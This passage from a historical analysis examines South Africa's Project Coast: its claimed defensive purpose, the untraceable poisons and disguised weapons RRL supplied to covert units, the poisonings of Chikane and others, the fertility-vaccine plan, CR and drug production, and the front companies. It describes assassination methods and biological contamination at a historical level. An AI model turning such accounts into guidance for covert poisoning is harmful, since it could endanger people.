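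Malan made his decision five years before Heyndrickx's reports, so they cannot explain it, whatever happened to the UNITA soldiers. At most, the reports gave the SADF a reason to continue the programme and take protection more seriously.

### How late the protection came

A commander who expects a gas attack needs masks and suits, soldiers trained to use them, and some idea of how long people can fight while wearing them. Gould and Folb argue that a justified fear of gas in Angola should have led the programme to focus on these things, but for about five years it did not focus on them.

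Project Coast did some protective work from the start. Delta G's first chemists developed processes for making a decontaminant and CR, the tear gas that became the company's main product. Protective clothing, training and research into how the body copes with a sealed suit became a focus only after 1986. Davey testified that troop training began in 1988. The SADF had run a school for nuclear, biological and chemical defence in Cape Town since 1961, but a former chief of staff for intelligence said it taught only the use of tear gas and gas masks until the late 1980s.

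The work on weapons began before the work on defensive equipment. In 1985 the SADF and Armscor started a project, known for much of its existence as Keyboard, to give the military what its project officer called a limited offensive chemical capacity. They began Project Academic, which was to buy defensive equipment, as a study in 1986 or 1987. They made it an emergency purchase during the battles of 1987 and 1988 because they thought the chemical threat had grown. One would expect such a rush from an army that took the threat seriously, and there is no sign of a similar one in 1981.

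The equipment reached few of the soldiers who might have needed it. Danie du Toit served in Angola in 1987 with 7 Medical Battalion, the unit Basson commanded. He stated in an affidavit that troops in the field had no protective suits and were told to respond to a suspected gas attack by digging foxholes, crawling in and covering themselves with their ponchos. Even the battalion's specialist group had only 10 to 20 suits. The third premise, that the troops had no protection, was true in 1981, and if du Toit is right, it was still largely true six years into a programme meant to protect them.

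One answer from the programme's defenders is that the suits were close to useless in the climate. Willem Steenkamp, a defence analyst and part-time soldier, tried one on at a training camp in the late 1980s and found that people collapsed from heat exhaustion after about five minutes. But the heat was just as severe in 1981, and was a reason to start looking for better materials and working methods at once. Technotek, a private firm, received a contract to look for suitable materials only in 1986.

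Another possible explanation for the delay is Viljoen's complaint that nobody would help. Western governments may well have refused, but private suppliers were available. Charles van Remoortere, a Belgian businessman, was trying to sell protective clothing to the South African security forces in the early 1980s. He met Basson in 1984 or 1985 and took him to see a Belgian manufacturer in 1986. Knobel later said that the SADF had been ready to buy what it needed on the black market or to "steal technology". If so, the arms embargo does not explain the delay.

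Deterrence could justify making weapons before protective suits, but a weapon can deter only those who know about it, and most of the SADF's own senior officers did not know about Project Coast. The nearest thing to a public signal was the training camp. A well-placed source told Steenkamp that the lectures were a propaganda exercise, and that word of them was supposed to spread and make the SADF look prepared. South Africa also had nuclear weapons as a deterrent, which Malan said it would have used only in retaliation for a nuclear or chemical attack. Gould observes that if this was the plan, the country did not need chemical weapons to deter a chemical attack.

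Davey's experience suggests a better argument for protective work. He said troops had lost "certain battles" when word spread that someone was about to use chemicals, and that few soldiers would hold their position in smoke they thought was poisonous. An unfounded fear can therefore do military damage, but the remedy is to give soldiers masks and training.

### The stated objectives and the 1990 philosophy

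The programme's own papers do not describe a purely defensive project. The TRC drew a list of five objectives from them:

- developing chemical agents for controlling crowds;
- researching both offensive and defensive chemical and biological warfare;
- developing offensive chemical and biological weapons for operational use;
- developing defensive training for troops;
- developing and making protective clothing.

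Basson was blunter in a November 1989 paper about privatising the companies. He listed research into chemical warfare, biological warfare and weapon systems, and put the word "offensive" beside each. He also described a support service for Special Forces, military intelligence, the police and the civilian intelligence service, which covered preparing and transporting equipment for covert operations and training people to use it.

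Knobel gave the TRC a very different account in 1998. He said the project had never developed "classical" chemical or biological weapons, and that there was "no intent ever to use any of those weapons on the battlefield". Gould and Folb reply that irritants and incapacitants can be weapons too, and Knobel admitted that the SADF had considered both. His denial of intent also covered only the battlefield, while Basson's covert service was for other kinds of operation, so the denial could be accurate and still leave out much of the programme.

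On 25 October 1990 Basson presented the SADF's chemical warfare philosophy to its most senior commanders. It had three main elements: the SADF claimed a right to use non-lethal chemicals in reply to an attack, would make chemical warfare part of all its conventional operations, and was willing to use chemicals first when the state's survival was at stake. Basson's example of such a threat was the "massive violence in the current revolutionary situation".

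Only the first of these resembles the defence of troops in Angola. It also fits the reservation under which many countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. The third is about keeping a government in power against its own population. A defender could call that riot control, which even the CWC permits. But Basson was describing chemical weapons for the survival of the state, and under the general purpose criterion a chemical's status depends on its intended use. The passage is more striking because De Klerk had already legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, in February 1990 and ordered an end to the production of lethal agents in March. At the October meeting the commanders decided to continue developing one irritant and three incapacitants as weapons.

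A paper from 1990 cannot prove what Malan and Viljoen intended in 1981. But Viljoen told Gould that crowd control had been an aim from the beginning, alongside protecting the troops, so the idea of using chemicals inside South Africa was not a late addition.

### The missing biological threat

The threat in Angola, real or not, was always chemical. De Villiers wrote in the 1970s that biological warfare was no danger to South Africa and that troops needed no special training for it, although he saw a limited use for biological weapons in clandestine operations. No public document shows that anyone later revised that judgement. Even if the air filters, the embalming truck and most of what Heyndrickx reported proved everything the SADF said they did, they would be irrelevant to a biological programme.

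Basson's briefings hid this gap by treating chemical and biological warfare as one subject. When he did mention the biological threat to De Klerk in 1990, he wrote that he could not describe it because the techniques were developing so quickly. He added that South Africa was "constantly producing new organisms" to develop prevention and treatment.

The surviving lists of research at RRL do not support that description. Schalk van Rensburg, a former director there, reviewed 163 military projects for the TRC. He found that 66 percent concerned potentially lethal toxins, and that only 6 percent of those, or six or seven projects, dealt with treating or neutralising them. Some of the others could have had a defensive use, since a doctor has to know how a poison works to treat a poisoning. But a laboratory devoted to prevention and treatment would surely have done more of both.

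Some officers have said that RRL existed mainly to test Delta G's chemicals on animals. RRL did carry out such tests, but they do not explain its work with pathogens. Daan Goosen, RRL's first managing director, testified that the biological work was meant to supply the military and police with covert weapons for killing individuals. Gould accepts his explanation.

This work needed a different justification, which Basson supplied. According to Gould, he advised the SADF's leaders that other members of the BWC had no intention of letting the treaty stop them from pursuing biological weapons, so South Africa need not worry about complying. He made a similar claim in a 1991 paper about selling RRL, writing that its scientists were uneasy about new Western efforts to ban such weapons because they did not realise that "none of the involved countries are thinking of distancing themselves from biological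 weapons". Malan, General Liebenberg and the finance minister all signed the paper.

Basson was right that the Soviet Union was breaching the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), as it was running a huge biological weapons programme, but he was wrong to say that every country involved was doing the same. Another state's violation would not have released South Africa from its own obligations. If he had really feared Soviet biological weapons, the lawful response would have been to work on vaccines, detectors and treatments. Gould found no sign that anyone argued that the BWC did not apply to small quantities for use inside South Africa.

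### Three uses of the defensive story

The claim that Project Coast was defensive helped its leaders at three different points, and it was not equally false at each of them.

Project Coast was first approved on defensive grounds. In early 1981 Viljoen believed that the Cubans probably had access to chemical weapons and would use them, and he persuaded Malan. He may well have been sincere. Gould herself concludes that the chemical side of the programme was a response to the Angolan threat as well as to unrest at home. But the generals relied on Basson for what they knew about other countries' programmes, and he misinformed them. After his trip abroad in 1981 he reported that foreign programmes did their offensive research in civilian front companies, which was not how the American, British or Soviet programmes worked. He also told them that the United States and the Soviet Union had turned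 from lethal agents to non-lethal ones, although the Pentagon was seeking permission to build new nerve gas weapons at the time. Both errors favoured the kind of programme he went on to run.

Wouter Basson used the same story to recruit scientists. His first choice to set up Delta G was Willie Basson, a chemistry professor at the University of Pretoria who was not related to him. The professor recalled that Wouter Basson spoke "vaguely" of a chemical threat, said that stockpiles had turned up in Mozambique and Angola, and asked for a proposal for a chemical defence facility. The Surgeon General obtained permission from the head of the university, and three young scientists were soon helping with the plans. A scientist who joined on those terms could sincerely believe that the work was defensive. The professor left in 1985 after an accusation of fraud, which Gould thinks was fabricated, and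 later said that he had already had misgivings about the programme's direction.

Koekemoer, who later headed Delta G's research department, told the TRC that his work was "no different from the work conducted at Porton Down and Edgewood Arsenal", the British and American chemical defence centres. Many of his colleagues also believed that South Africa was at war and might face a chemical or biological attack. Good salaries and time for their own research made this easier to believe. Still, scientists recalled Basson assuring them that they were as free of guilt as a gun dealer whose customer misuses a revolver. People who thought they were making only masks and antidotes would not have needed that assurance, so some of them must have known that the work went beyond defence.

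After 1989, officers used the story to explain the programme to politicians and then to investigators, adding to it over time. Basson's briefing for De Klerk in 1990 cited the shrapnel with traces of adamsite as evidence of a chemical threat, although Heyndrickx had found it some five years after Malan approved the programme. In 1993 Knobel told a new defence minister, Eugene Louw, that Soviet and Cuban forces could have attacked South Africa through Namibia. But General H. D. E. V. du Toit, who headed military intelligence in the mid-1970s, said he did not think the military had ever considered an attack from the north feasible. He added that nobody in the military read, spoke or studied Russian. Knobel gave his account of the filters and medical bags later still, in court. Witnesses give more detail when lawyers question them, so the additions do not prove invention, but none can be checked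 against a record from 1981.

A defensive purpose could not explain some of the evidence, such as a list of poisoned household items that RRL had supplied to covert operators. At the TRC hearing, Knobel acknowledged that the items were assassination weapons and that supplying them would not be part of a legitimate defensive programme.

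## The assassination and crowd-control work

Project Coast had two main kinds of product. RRL supplied small amounts of poison and disease-causing bacteria to covert police and military units, and Delta G made chemicals by the tonne for use on crowds. The evidence of what the laboratories made is much better than the evidence of how people used it.

Demand for covert poisons predated the programme. In 1979 Special Forces set up a secret unit called Barnacle to kill people whom officers saw as enemies of the state, including members of the SADF who might reveal secrets. A document of December 1980 listed "eliminations" and "conducting chemical operations" among its purposes, eight months before Viljoen released money for Project Coast's feasibility study. In January 1981 the head of Special Forces signed a version that replaced the second phrase with "conducting super sensitive operations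 as instructed". Barnacle's successor, the Civil Co-operation Bureau (CCB), later received some of RRL's products.

### The search for an untraceable poison

Daan Goosen testified that RRL was looking for a lethal poison that a pathologist could not find, or at least could not trace to the laboratory or the military. He said Basson first made such a request in 1983, before RRL existed, when he asked for a black mamba and its venom so that someone could kill a state enemy and make the death look like a snakebite. Prosecutors thought the target was Roland Hunter, a conscript who was leaking military secrets to the ANC. The police arrested Hunter before anyone could carry out such a plan, and the prosecutors never proved that he was the target.

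RRL's papers support Goosen's account of its aim. A report of August 1985 listed as an advantage that a group of veterinary drugs would be untraceable after a death. Another scientist, Klaus Psotta, studied how a poison behaved in tobacco and spirits. At Basson's trial, a lawyer asked Psotta whether he had imagined anyone using it against enemies of the state. Psotta, who had no objection in principle, replied that in the political climate of the time it was almost impossible to imagine any other purpose for poisoned whisky, gin and cigarettes.

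His answer matters because some of this research had a protective side. André Immelman, RRL's head of research, thought that work on the same poison might lead to a better treatment for pesticide poisoning, and RRL registered a project for that purpose. Developing a treatment requires some of the poison, but gives no reason to put it in gin. Immelman also testified that the work was an ideal cover for building a laboratory to handle nerve agents, which needed the same safety precautions.

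Goosen also recalled colleagues discussing possible targets, including the communist leader Joe Slovo. Someone remarked that Nelson Mandela's release from prison would be less of a political problem if he developed cancer first. Goosen described this as informal talk, not a research project.

### The disguised weapons

In 1987 Jan Lourens's private engineering business began making weapons for delivering poison. Lourens designed them and Phil Morgan, a machinist who had made booby-trapped devices during the Rhodesian war, built them. The weapons looked like ordinary objects, including signet rings, a bicycle pump, and umbrellas and walking sticks intended for Europe. Lourens said he and Morgan made 30 to 40 poison-carrying screwdrivers. They also made about seven weapons for use in prisons, where a killing would look like the result of a brawl.

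Gould and Folb write that Lourens buried the weapons on his farm after trying to report them to senior officers, and that he dug them up in 1997 under the supervision of the Attorney-General. The recovery confirms that the weapons existed, but not who ordered them or whether anyone used them.

Lourens testified that in 1988 or 1989 he took one of the weapons and some poison to England for Trevor Floyd, a CCB operator. While demonstrating it, he got a trace of the poison on his lips and briefly lost consciousness. Floyd's targets were Ronnie Kasrils and Pallo Jordan, two exiled ANC leaders. Floyd never got a chance to attack them and threw the weapon and the poison into the Thames.

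### The 1989 sales list

A list headed *Verkope*, Afrikaans for "sales", was among the papers in Basson's trunks. Immelman testified that he had written it to record what he gave to people Basson had introduced to him. The recipients included policemen, a doctor linked to the CCB and a military psychologist. RRL had put poisons or bacteria into beer, whisky, chocolates, cigarettes, sugar and deodorant, and anthrax spores on the gum of an envelope. Immelman also listed 32 bottles of cholera bacteria.

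Poisoned chocolate had no apparent use in testing masks or vaccines. Most of the items were suited to killing one or a few people, which fits Goosen's account of RRL's purpose.

Basson said he had never seen the list before his bail hearing. According to him, the chief of the SADF had told him to help the Security Police, who were having problems with incapacitants. He said he introduced three of their officers to Immelman, RRL's head of research, and never learned what they received. He also said the items beside his name must have been for research or training. The judge accepted that Basson did not know about the poisons, but whether or not he knew, Immelman was giving assassination weapons to the police.

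The list is strong evidence that RRL supplied these items, but it does little to show that anyone used them. Researchers who checked 18 of the substances found some sign of use or planned use for only four.

### Who was poisoned

Gould and Folb list about 40 alleged poisonings and plots between 1977 and 1993. Whether each one happened and whether Project Coast supplied the poison are separate questions.

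| Case | Did it happen? | Did Project Coast supply the poison? |
|---|---|---|
| Killing of SWAPO prisoners, from 1979 | Almost certainly. Some of the killers confessed in court. | Unproved. The killings began before the project. |
| Attempt to poison Frank Chikane, 1989 | Yes. Five men pleaded guilty. | Probably, but laboratory tests did not find the suspected poison. |
| Contamination of a SWAPO camp's water, 1989 | Probably. A CCB officer said he had ordered it. | Probably. Cholera was on the sales list. |
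| Poisoned beer given to Enoch Dlamini, an ANC member, 1989 | Probably. A military intelligence officer described it. | Probably. RRL scientists said the company had poisoned cans of beer. |
| Illness at an ANC meeting, 1989 | Uncertain. The evidence is second-hand. | An RRL scientist said he had contaminated sugar for it. |
| Gas attack on Mozambican troops, 1992 | Disputed. | Unknown. |

#### Prisoners and captives

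Johan Theron, Barnacle's security officer, estimated that he had killed hundreds of SWAPO prisoners. He said the military's detention barracks in Namibia were overcrowded and that released prisoners could have exposed South African soldiers who posed as guerrillas. He and his colleagues injected the prisoners with medical drugs and dropped their bodies into the sea from an aircraft. Barnacle's first commander said he first took part in one of these flights in July 1979.

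At Basson's trial, Judge Hartzenberg accepted the confessions of Theron and other soldiers but rejected their claim that Basson had supplied the drugs. This distinction makes some sense, because a man gains little by falsely confessing to murder but may gain by blaming a superior. Still, a motive to shift blame does not prove an accusation false. The drugs were ordinary medicines, so they need not have come from a Project Coast laboratory.

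The evidence of experiments on people has the same problem. Kobus Bothma, a military doctor, testified that in the mid-1980s Basson gave him an ointment, which he smeared on one of three captives to see what it would do. It had no visible effect. The three men were then killed by injection, although Bothma and Theron disagreed about whether Bothma had given any of the injections. Danie Phaal, another Barnacle operator, said Basson had given him a liquid to slip into a SWAPO detainee's drink as an experiment. The man bled heavily, and Phaal later heard that he had died. Basson denied both stories, and the judge did not accept that he was involved. But all three witnesses had admitted taking part in serious crimes, so the incidents themselves probably took place.

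#### Frank Chikane

The best-documented victim is the Reverend Frank Chikane, a church leader and opponent of apartheid who fell ill in 1989. Immelman testified that he had given paraoxon, a poison related to pesticides, to three policemen he knew as Chris, Gert and Manie. He suspected they had put it on Chikane's underwear. According to the Mail & Guardian, the judge found it "entirely likely" that someone had contaminated Chikane's clothes. But he ruled that the prosecution had not proved that the substance was paraoxon or that the three men were responsible. He accepted an FBI report that tests had found no paraoxon on the clothes.

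Five years after that judgment, the policemen Christoffel Smith, Gert Otto and Hermanus van Staden pleaded guilty to attempted murder, as did Adriaan Vlok, the former police minister, and Johannes van der Merwe, the former police commissioner (Pikoli, 2007, *V Pikoli on judgement against A Vlok*). Vlok and van der Merwe each received a suspended ten-year sentence.

The pleas removed the judge's doubt about who tried to kill Chikane. They also made Immelman a more credible witness, because he had described the right three men before they confessed. The negative tests still leave some doubt about the poison, although someone who intended to kill Chikane would have had little reason to ask RRL for a harmless substance.

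#### The water supply in Namibia

The cholera on the sales list could have harmed a whole community, while almost everything else on it was meant for use against individuals. In 1989 Namibia was preparing for the election that would lead to its independence. Pieter Botes, a CCB officer, testified that he received a bottle of cholera bacteria and told one of his men to contaminate the water of a SWAPO camp. According to Gould and Folb, the aim was to disrupt the election. The water was chlorinated, and nobody became ill. Nobody knows what happened to the other 31 bottles on the list.

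CCB members allegedly received yellow fever virus for the same operation. This claim is more doubtful because RRL had nobody qualified to work with dangerous viruses.

RRL's managers had also considered producing far more. In 1987 they commissioned an engineering firm to design new laboratories and storage, at a cost of about 6.1 million rand. The RRL microbiologist Mike Odendaal was convinced that these were meant for large-scale production of biological weapons. Wynand Swanepoel, the managing director, dropped the plan two years later for lack of money. No known military doctrine called for such weapons, and it is unclear whether any general approved the plan or whether RRL's senior scientists were simply ambitious.

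#### Cases outside the programme

The security forces had other sources of poison, so a poisoning during these years does not by itself implicate Project Coast. Siphiwo Mtimkulu, a young activist, went to hospital soon after the police released him in 1981, and doctors found he had been poisoned with thallium, a toxic metal. He sued the police but disappeared before a court heard the case. The poison cannot have come from Project Coast's laboratories, where work began only in 1982. Clarke (2026), in *Dr Wouter Basson, please tell us who poisoned Siphiwo Mtimkulu*, was still asking whether Basson knew who did it.

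Koevoet, a South African police unit in Namibia, reportedly had tins of food that Rhodesian forces had poisoned with thallium in 1979 or 1980. Some of the unit's members ate the food by mistake in 1989. Basson then allegedly told a Delta G chemist to make a large quantity of an antidote, one of the few times the programme may have treated anyone for poisoning.

More cases may emerge. The Khampepe Commission, a South African inquiry into delays in prosecuting apartheid-era crimes, has been hearing evidence in 2026 about poisonings. *Apartheid security apparatus withheld wider 'hit list' of activists, inquiry hears* (Thamm, 2026) reported testimony that officials had also concealed the names of those who authorised killings. In October Eugene de Kock, a former police death-squad commander who had served in Koevoet, told the commission about thallium poisonings (Westerdale, 2026, *Eugene de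 Kock recounts thallium poisonings and source of bombing instructions*).

#### The fertility research

RRL also worked on a vaccine that would make people infertile. Goosen told the TRC that he and Basson had discussed giving it to black South African women without their knowledge. Schalk van Rensburg, who oversaw the work, confirmed that this was the intention and said that fertility studies made up 18 per cent of RRL's projects. Basson had originally told van Rensburg that the vaccine was a contraceptive for women soldiers in UNITA. Riana Bornman, the chief researcher, denied knowing of any plan to use it on black women or knowing that the project was military.

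RRL registered the projects, which is strong evidence that the research took place. The evidence of its purpose comes mainly from two directors who had both fallen out with the programme's leaders, but they are more believable because they were also admitting their own part in a disgraceful plan. The World Health Organization also supported contraceptive research, so an outsider could not have identified the purpose from the experiments alone.

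RRL never produced a working vaccine, although the press wrongly reported in 1998 that it had made one that worked only on black women. Rappert and colleagues describe the project as a failed attempt at population control.

### What 203 files can prove

Basson's trunks contained 203 RRL project files. Goosen counted 177 on biological weapons and 26 on commercial work. Of the 177 biological weapons files, 34 dealt with antidotes or treatment.

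If Goosen classified the files correctly, 87 per cent of those in the trunks were about weapons, and only 19 per cent of the weapons files were about antidotes or treatment. An inspector could not apply these percentages to all of RRL's work, because the files were not a random sample. Basson or his associates may have kept the weapons files because they were the most sensitive, and left routine protective work at the laboratory. They may equally have destroyed the worst files and kept the rest.

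Missing files could change the protective share considerably. As a hypothetical example, if RRL had 400 military files and 223 of them were not in the trunks, the share could range from 34 out of 400 (about 9 per cent), if none of the missing files dealt with antidotes or treatment, to 257 out of 400 (about 64 per cent), if all of them did.

To argue that protective work made up half of the military files, a defender of the programme would have to show that at least 109 protective files are missing, even if every other file survived. Nobody has produced nearly that many. Some papers probably are missing, however, since Goosen expected 76 final reports and found only three among the 34 files on antidotes and treatment.

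The labels are another problem, because some of the 143 files could have had a protective use. After Swanepoel took over in 1986, RRL's microbiologists added the phrase "has military application" to their proposals so that managers would approve them. Adriaan Botha worked on a sheep vaccine this way, although he knew his method could also help someone make a weapon. A count based on such labels would include some ordinary science among the weapons projects. Goosen also had a grievance over losing his job as managing director in 1986. A careful inspector would ask someone else to classify the files without seeing Goosen's results.

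But even one authentic file describing how to hide a lethal poison in an everyday product would show that RRL did that work, however many vaccine files are missing. The inspector would therefore learn more by reading the 143 files than by counting them, especially if they showed who requested each project and whether the scientists cared about leaving traces.

### Tear gas and the calming agent

The official explanation for Delta G's work on crowd control began with the Soweto uprising of 1976. Lothar Neethling, the police forensic chief, told the TRC that the police had "nothing apart from guns" when the uprising broke out. But a South African company had been making the tear gas CS since the early 1960s, and Gould and Folb point out that the police had stocks of it but chose to use live ammunition.

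General Viljoen said the SADF had wanted a chemical that would calm a crowd, but Delta G mainly made CR, a stronger irritant than CS. It had produced about 20 tonnes by 1989, and the army and police used about half of that to fill weapons. But Gerald Cadwell, who worked on the production process, put the total at 24 tonnes by early 1987.

In 1993 General Knobel warned the defence minister that CR could cause panic in a large crowd if the police used it incorrectly. General Jannie Geldenhuys, who headed the SADF from 1985 to 1990 and chaired the committee supervising Project Coast, said he was surprised to learn that CR was not a calming agent. If he was telling the truth, he did not know what the project's main chemical product did.

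A state arms factory also filled 1,373 artillery shells with CR, for guns with a range of up to 40 kilometres. These shells were clearly meant for the battlefield, so the exception that treaties make for riot control could not cover them. Hand grenades filled with CR had a more plausible police use. Rudolph Badenhorst, a general who controlled the CR stores in 1986 and 1987, said soldiers routinely carried CR on township patrols. The authorities did not tell the public that the gas had changed, even when a health professional asked. No public records show how often it was used.

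### The street drugs

The generals' claim about a calming agent fits Delta G's other research better. In 1983 the police minister, the police commissioner and the Surgeon General agreed that Neethling should give Basson confiscated drugs for research. Neethling explained that sleeping drugs might reduce a crowd's anger and allow the police to use less force. They chose three street drugs, methaqualone, LSD and cannabis, although legal sedatives such as Valium were available. After six years of work on cannabis, Delta G had nothing it could use in a weapon.

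Methaqualone also performed poorly. In 1987 the Surgeon General authorised tests, and Knobel believed that soldiers had volunteered for exposure to the drug. They suffered swelling and severe tension, and the drug took a long time to have even a slight effect. Knobel said these results led to a search for better versions. But production reports show that Delta G was still making ordinary methaqualone in August 1988, under a code-name that suggested a refinery catalyst. Delta G made about a tonne in all.

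Some of the drugs left the programme as tablets, which are even harder to reconcile with crowd control because police cannot calm a riot with them. Steven Beukes, a pharmacist doing his military service, testified that in 1985, on Basson's orders, he made methaqualone tablets stamped with the marks of the legal brand. Basson's lawyers suggested that the tablets might have been fakes with no active ingredient, which Special Forces could use to infiltrate ANC smuggling routes. The tablets may instead have been meant to raise money for covert operations, enrich individuals or damage communities where addiction was already common. Phaal claimed that in 1992 Basson had offered him 100,000 tablets to sell for himself. None of these explanations has been proved.

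Delta G made 912 kilograms of MDMA in 1992 and early 1993. The SADF said this was for crowd control too, but Johan Koekemoer, the chemist in charge of making it, doubted that it would work. Beukes estimated that he had filled a million capsules with the programme's drugs. Gould and Folb conclude that chemical warfare cannot explain making a tonne of either methaqualone or MDMA, and that the real purpose is unknown.

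## How the front companies worked

Project Coast relied on what Gould and Folb call a "myriad of front companies", but only Delta G, RRL and Infladel were fronts in the strict sense. The others were either ordinary suppliers or private firms that got most of their money from the programme.

| Kind of company | Who really owns it | What it hides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractor | Its shareholders, or the state openly | Details of its military work | Swartklip Products, which loaded CR into grenades and shells |
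| Private firm with one secret client | Its shareholders | Who pays for most of its work | Protechnik, which tested protective clothing |
| Front company | The state, through people who hold the shares on its behalf | That the state owns and directs it | Delta G, RRL |

The difference between a front and a private firm matters most when someone sells the company, because a private firm's owners are entitled to the proceeds, while the proceeds from a front should go back to the state.

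### Where the idea came from

The SADF's commanders chose front companies over internal units because Basson had told them in 1981 that other countries did all their offensive work through such companies. Gould corrects this claim but likens Project Coast to the Soviet programme, which used organisations that looked civilian.

Her correction and her comparison can both be right, because Basson's claim was about *all* offensive work. The United States and Britain had done theirs in government laboratories. The Soviet Union did much of its biological work in Biopreparat, which was supposedly a pharmaceutical complex, but its army had laboratories too. Basson was therefore wrong about the United States and Britain and half right about the Soviet Union. He probably didn't learn about Biopreparat on his travels, because Western governments discovered the scale of its weapons work only after one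 of its directors defected in 1989.

The generals had better reasons for using fronts than the one Basson gave them. Gould quotes a former deputy director of Biopreparat, who wrote that its civilian appearance allowed it to join international conferences and obtain disease strains from foreign collections, which a military laboratory could not have done. South African fronts had the same advantages, and they could also buy equipment more easily under sanctions and pay scientists more than the military's salary scales allowed.

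Delta G and RRL had shares that someone had to hold, which created a risk that their managers would become their owners. Biopreparat, their Soviet counterpart, did not carry this risk while the Soviet system lasted, because it was a state body in an economy without private shareholders.

### Setting up a front

After the minister authorised the companies, Infladel passed money from the SADF's secret fund to Delta G and RRL, so that the military did not fund either laboratory directly. Infladel also ran a technical library with a computer link to American databases, one of only two such links in South Africa at the time. According to Jan Lourens, the company's name was short for *in flagrante delicto*, Latin for "caught in the act".

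RRL's first shareholders were four of its directors: Daan Goosen, André Immelman, Schalk van Rensburg and Dawid Spamer, the head of administration. Each received a certificate for an equal share and at the same time signed a share transfer form that left the date and the new owner's name blank. Whoever held the forms could fill them in and take the shares at any time. On paper, the four directors owned a private laboratory, but they understood that the state was paying for it and did not expect to gain from their shares.

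RRL started in a few offices in a shopping centre north of Pretoria, under the name Interlaboratories. It then bought 350 hectares near the Roodeplaat Dam, where other agricultural facilities already operated. It built there in stages, beginning with the animal centre, so that building an advanced laboratory would attract less attention. Delta G's managers likewise chose a site among similar businesses, the chemical companies of Midrand.

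Waste could have exposed either company's real work. RRL killed more animals than an ordinary commercial laboratory would have, so its planners put an incinerator beside the animal laboratories to hide the number of carcasses from observers, including satellites. Delta G's designers included a waste treatment plant, but Hennie Jordaan, a senior chemist there, said that the waste was fairly harmless and that a commercial firm took it away. The company later used the idle plant to make a herbicide for sugar cane.

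### Real customers

The herbicide was one of several commercial products that supported Delta G's cover. RRL presented itself as a contract research company working in medicine, farming, veterinary science and related fields, and it did have some outside clients. Internally, it marked its secret projects with an H, for "hard", and later with an R.

Van Rensburg estimated that commercial work grew from 5 per cent of RRL's projects to about 30 per cent, but never took more than 10 per cent of the budget. RRL therefore looked more commercial by number of projects than by spending. General Liebenberg later wrote that the company had earned very little from anyone except the SADF. Until just before its privatisation in 1991, RRL did not follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of quality standards for research laboratories. This made it harder to attract customers, and an outsider might have wondered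 how such an expensive laboratory expected to support itself.

Commercial work makes a front company much harder to expose, because customers can truthfully say they ordered a test and received the results. The work can also produce something useful. But it is not evidence of what the company's other projects are for, and at Roodeplaat Research Laboratories (RRL) those projects received at least nine-tenths of the money.

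### Recruiting and keeping staff

The companies drew their scientists from universities and public research bodies, often through personal contacts. Goosen had been running an animal research centre attached to a Pretoria hospital, and one of its projects studied the treatment of injuries for the SADF. In 1982, chemists from Delta G asked him how to test "household chemicals" on animals, giving swimming-pool acid as an example. Gould says this was certainly a cover story. The following year Goosen agreed to set up RRL, and he hired colleagues he already trusted. Basson recruited van Rensburg from the South African Medical Research Council.

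By 1987 Delta G employed 165 people, of whom about 20 were scientists doing research, development or production. Its managers had cut the number of black employees from 55 to 49 after what a company report called "problems" with the Chemical Workers Union, and had decided to hire more white staff.

Every scientist signed a secrecy undertaking and went through a long security clearance, so even new recruits had reason to suspect a link to the military. But some knew very little. Lucia Steenkamp, a junior scientist at Delta G, was doing doctoral research related to AIDS and reported on it to Basson every four months. She thought he was a client from the state arms company, Armscor, and didn't ask why it would be interested in AIDS.

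Until December 1984, Gerald Cadwell, who worked on tear gas production at Delta G, believed tear gas was the company's only business. Then, while clearing up after a laboratory fire, he found a five-kilogram bottle of sodium cyanide and "nearly died of shock on the spot", according to Gould and Folb. Cyanide has ordinary industrial uses, so the bottle did not prove anyone was making a lethal weapon, but Cadwell's reaction suggests he had believed the cover story.

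When raw materials arrived, staff removed the labels and gave the materials code-names. The production manager, Corrie Botha, received instructions for each process without being told what the plant was making, although he could often work it out.

The cover was less convincing to other scientists. Chemists in Pretoria jokingly called Delta G *die geheimsinnige organisasie*, "the secretive organisation". The engineers who designed RRL's abandoned extension used the words "nerve agents" and "Group 3 pathogenic organisms" in their plans. Gould thinks fear and the general secrecy of the apartheid years kept the local scientists from asking awkward questions.

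### Buying under sanctions

Delta G had its own purchasing officer but also used Organochem, a company Basson had set up. Organochem's head, Jerry Brandt, had experience evading sanctions for Armscor. Such buyers dealt on the black market and used false end-user certificates, which misstate who will receive the goods.

The front companies' methods helped the programme get supplies but also risked exposing it. In 1990 American authorities arrested Brandt and a colleague, Grant Wentzel, for trying to export equipment for making microchips to Hungary. Both pleaded guilty. Basson paid for Brandt to return to the United States for sentencing and went with him to court, where Basson could easily have drawn attention to the programme. Gould could not establish why Basson took the risk.

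Brandt once could not find a starting material for MDMA, so Delta G's marketing manager made some in his garage with two of the company's chemists, who hoped to earn extra money. A fire nearly destroyed the house. Philip Mijburgh, who was by then running Delta G, reprimanded the manager for endangering the project's security.

Another company, Intramex, sold Delta G's CR tear gas to Armscor. Basson said that Armscor needed the gas for weapons but was not meant to know who made it, so Intramex bought it from Delta G and resold it with its own costs added. This meant one part of the state was buying from another, and Gould finds it implausible that the military could not have supplied itself directly.

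### The private satellites

By the end of 1986 Basson had replaced the founding directors of both laboratories with former members of the medical unit he commanded. Mijburgh, a doctor and the nephew of defence minister Magnus Malan, took over Delta G, and Wynand Swanepoel, a dentist, took over RRL. Jordaan noticed a photograph on Mijburgh's wall that showed Basson, Mijburgh, Swanepoel and Lourens in a group of bare-chested young men at an army camp, most of them holding heavy weapons.

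Members of the same circle then founded private companies to supply the programme. In 1986 Lourens started Systems Research and Development in his garage. One division serviced fast cars he had modified for the unit, and another made surveillance equipment. A workshop called QB Laboratories packed CR into hand-held sprays for the police, and from 1987 it also made the disguised assassination weapons. No minister had authorised any of these businesses as a front, so some of the programme's most incriminating work took place outside the official structure.

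Lourens owned 20 per cent of his company. The rest belonged to WPW Investments, a Cayman Islands company that Basson told him represented foreign investors. Prosecutors later argued that Basson owned WPW. He denied it, and the judge found that the WPW companies had operated for the SADF's benefit.

Some of the satellite companies did useful protective work. Brian Davey, who designed the SADF's defensive training, needed somewhere to study how soldiers coped with protective suits in the heat. Basson said the SADF probably wouldn't build such a facility but would give contracts to an independent company, and he put Davey in touch with WPW for finance. The resulting company, Lifestyle Management, also sold fitness and occupational health services.

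This arrangement meant the SADF did not have to manage another institution, but it left Basson, a serving officer, recommending both the supplier and its source of finance. Gould says Basson did not consult General Knobel, General Liebenberg or any other senior officer about the wider restructuring. As a result, nobody weighed the danger of giving private companies the skills to make chemical weapons.

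### What the companies cost

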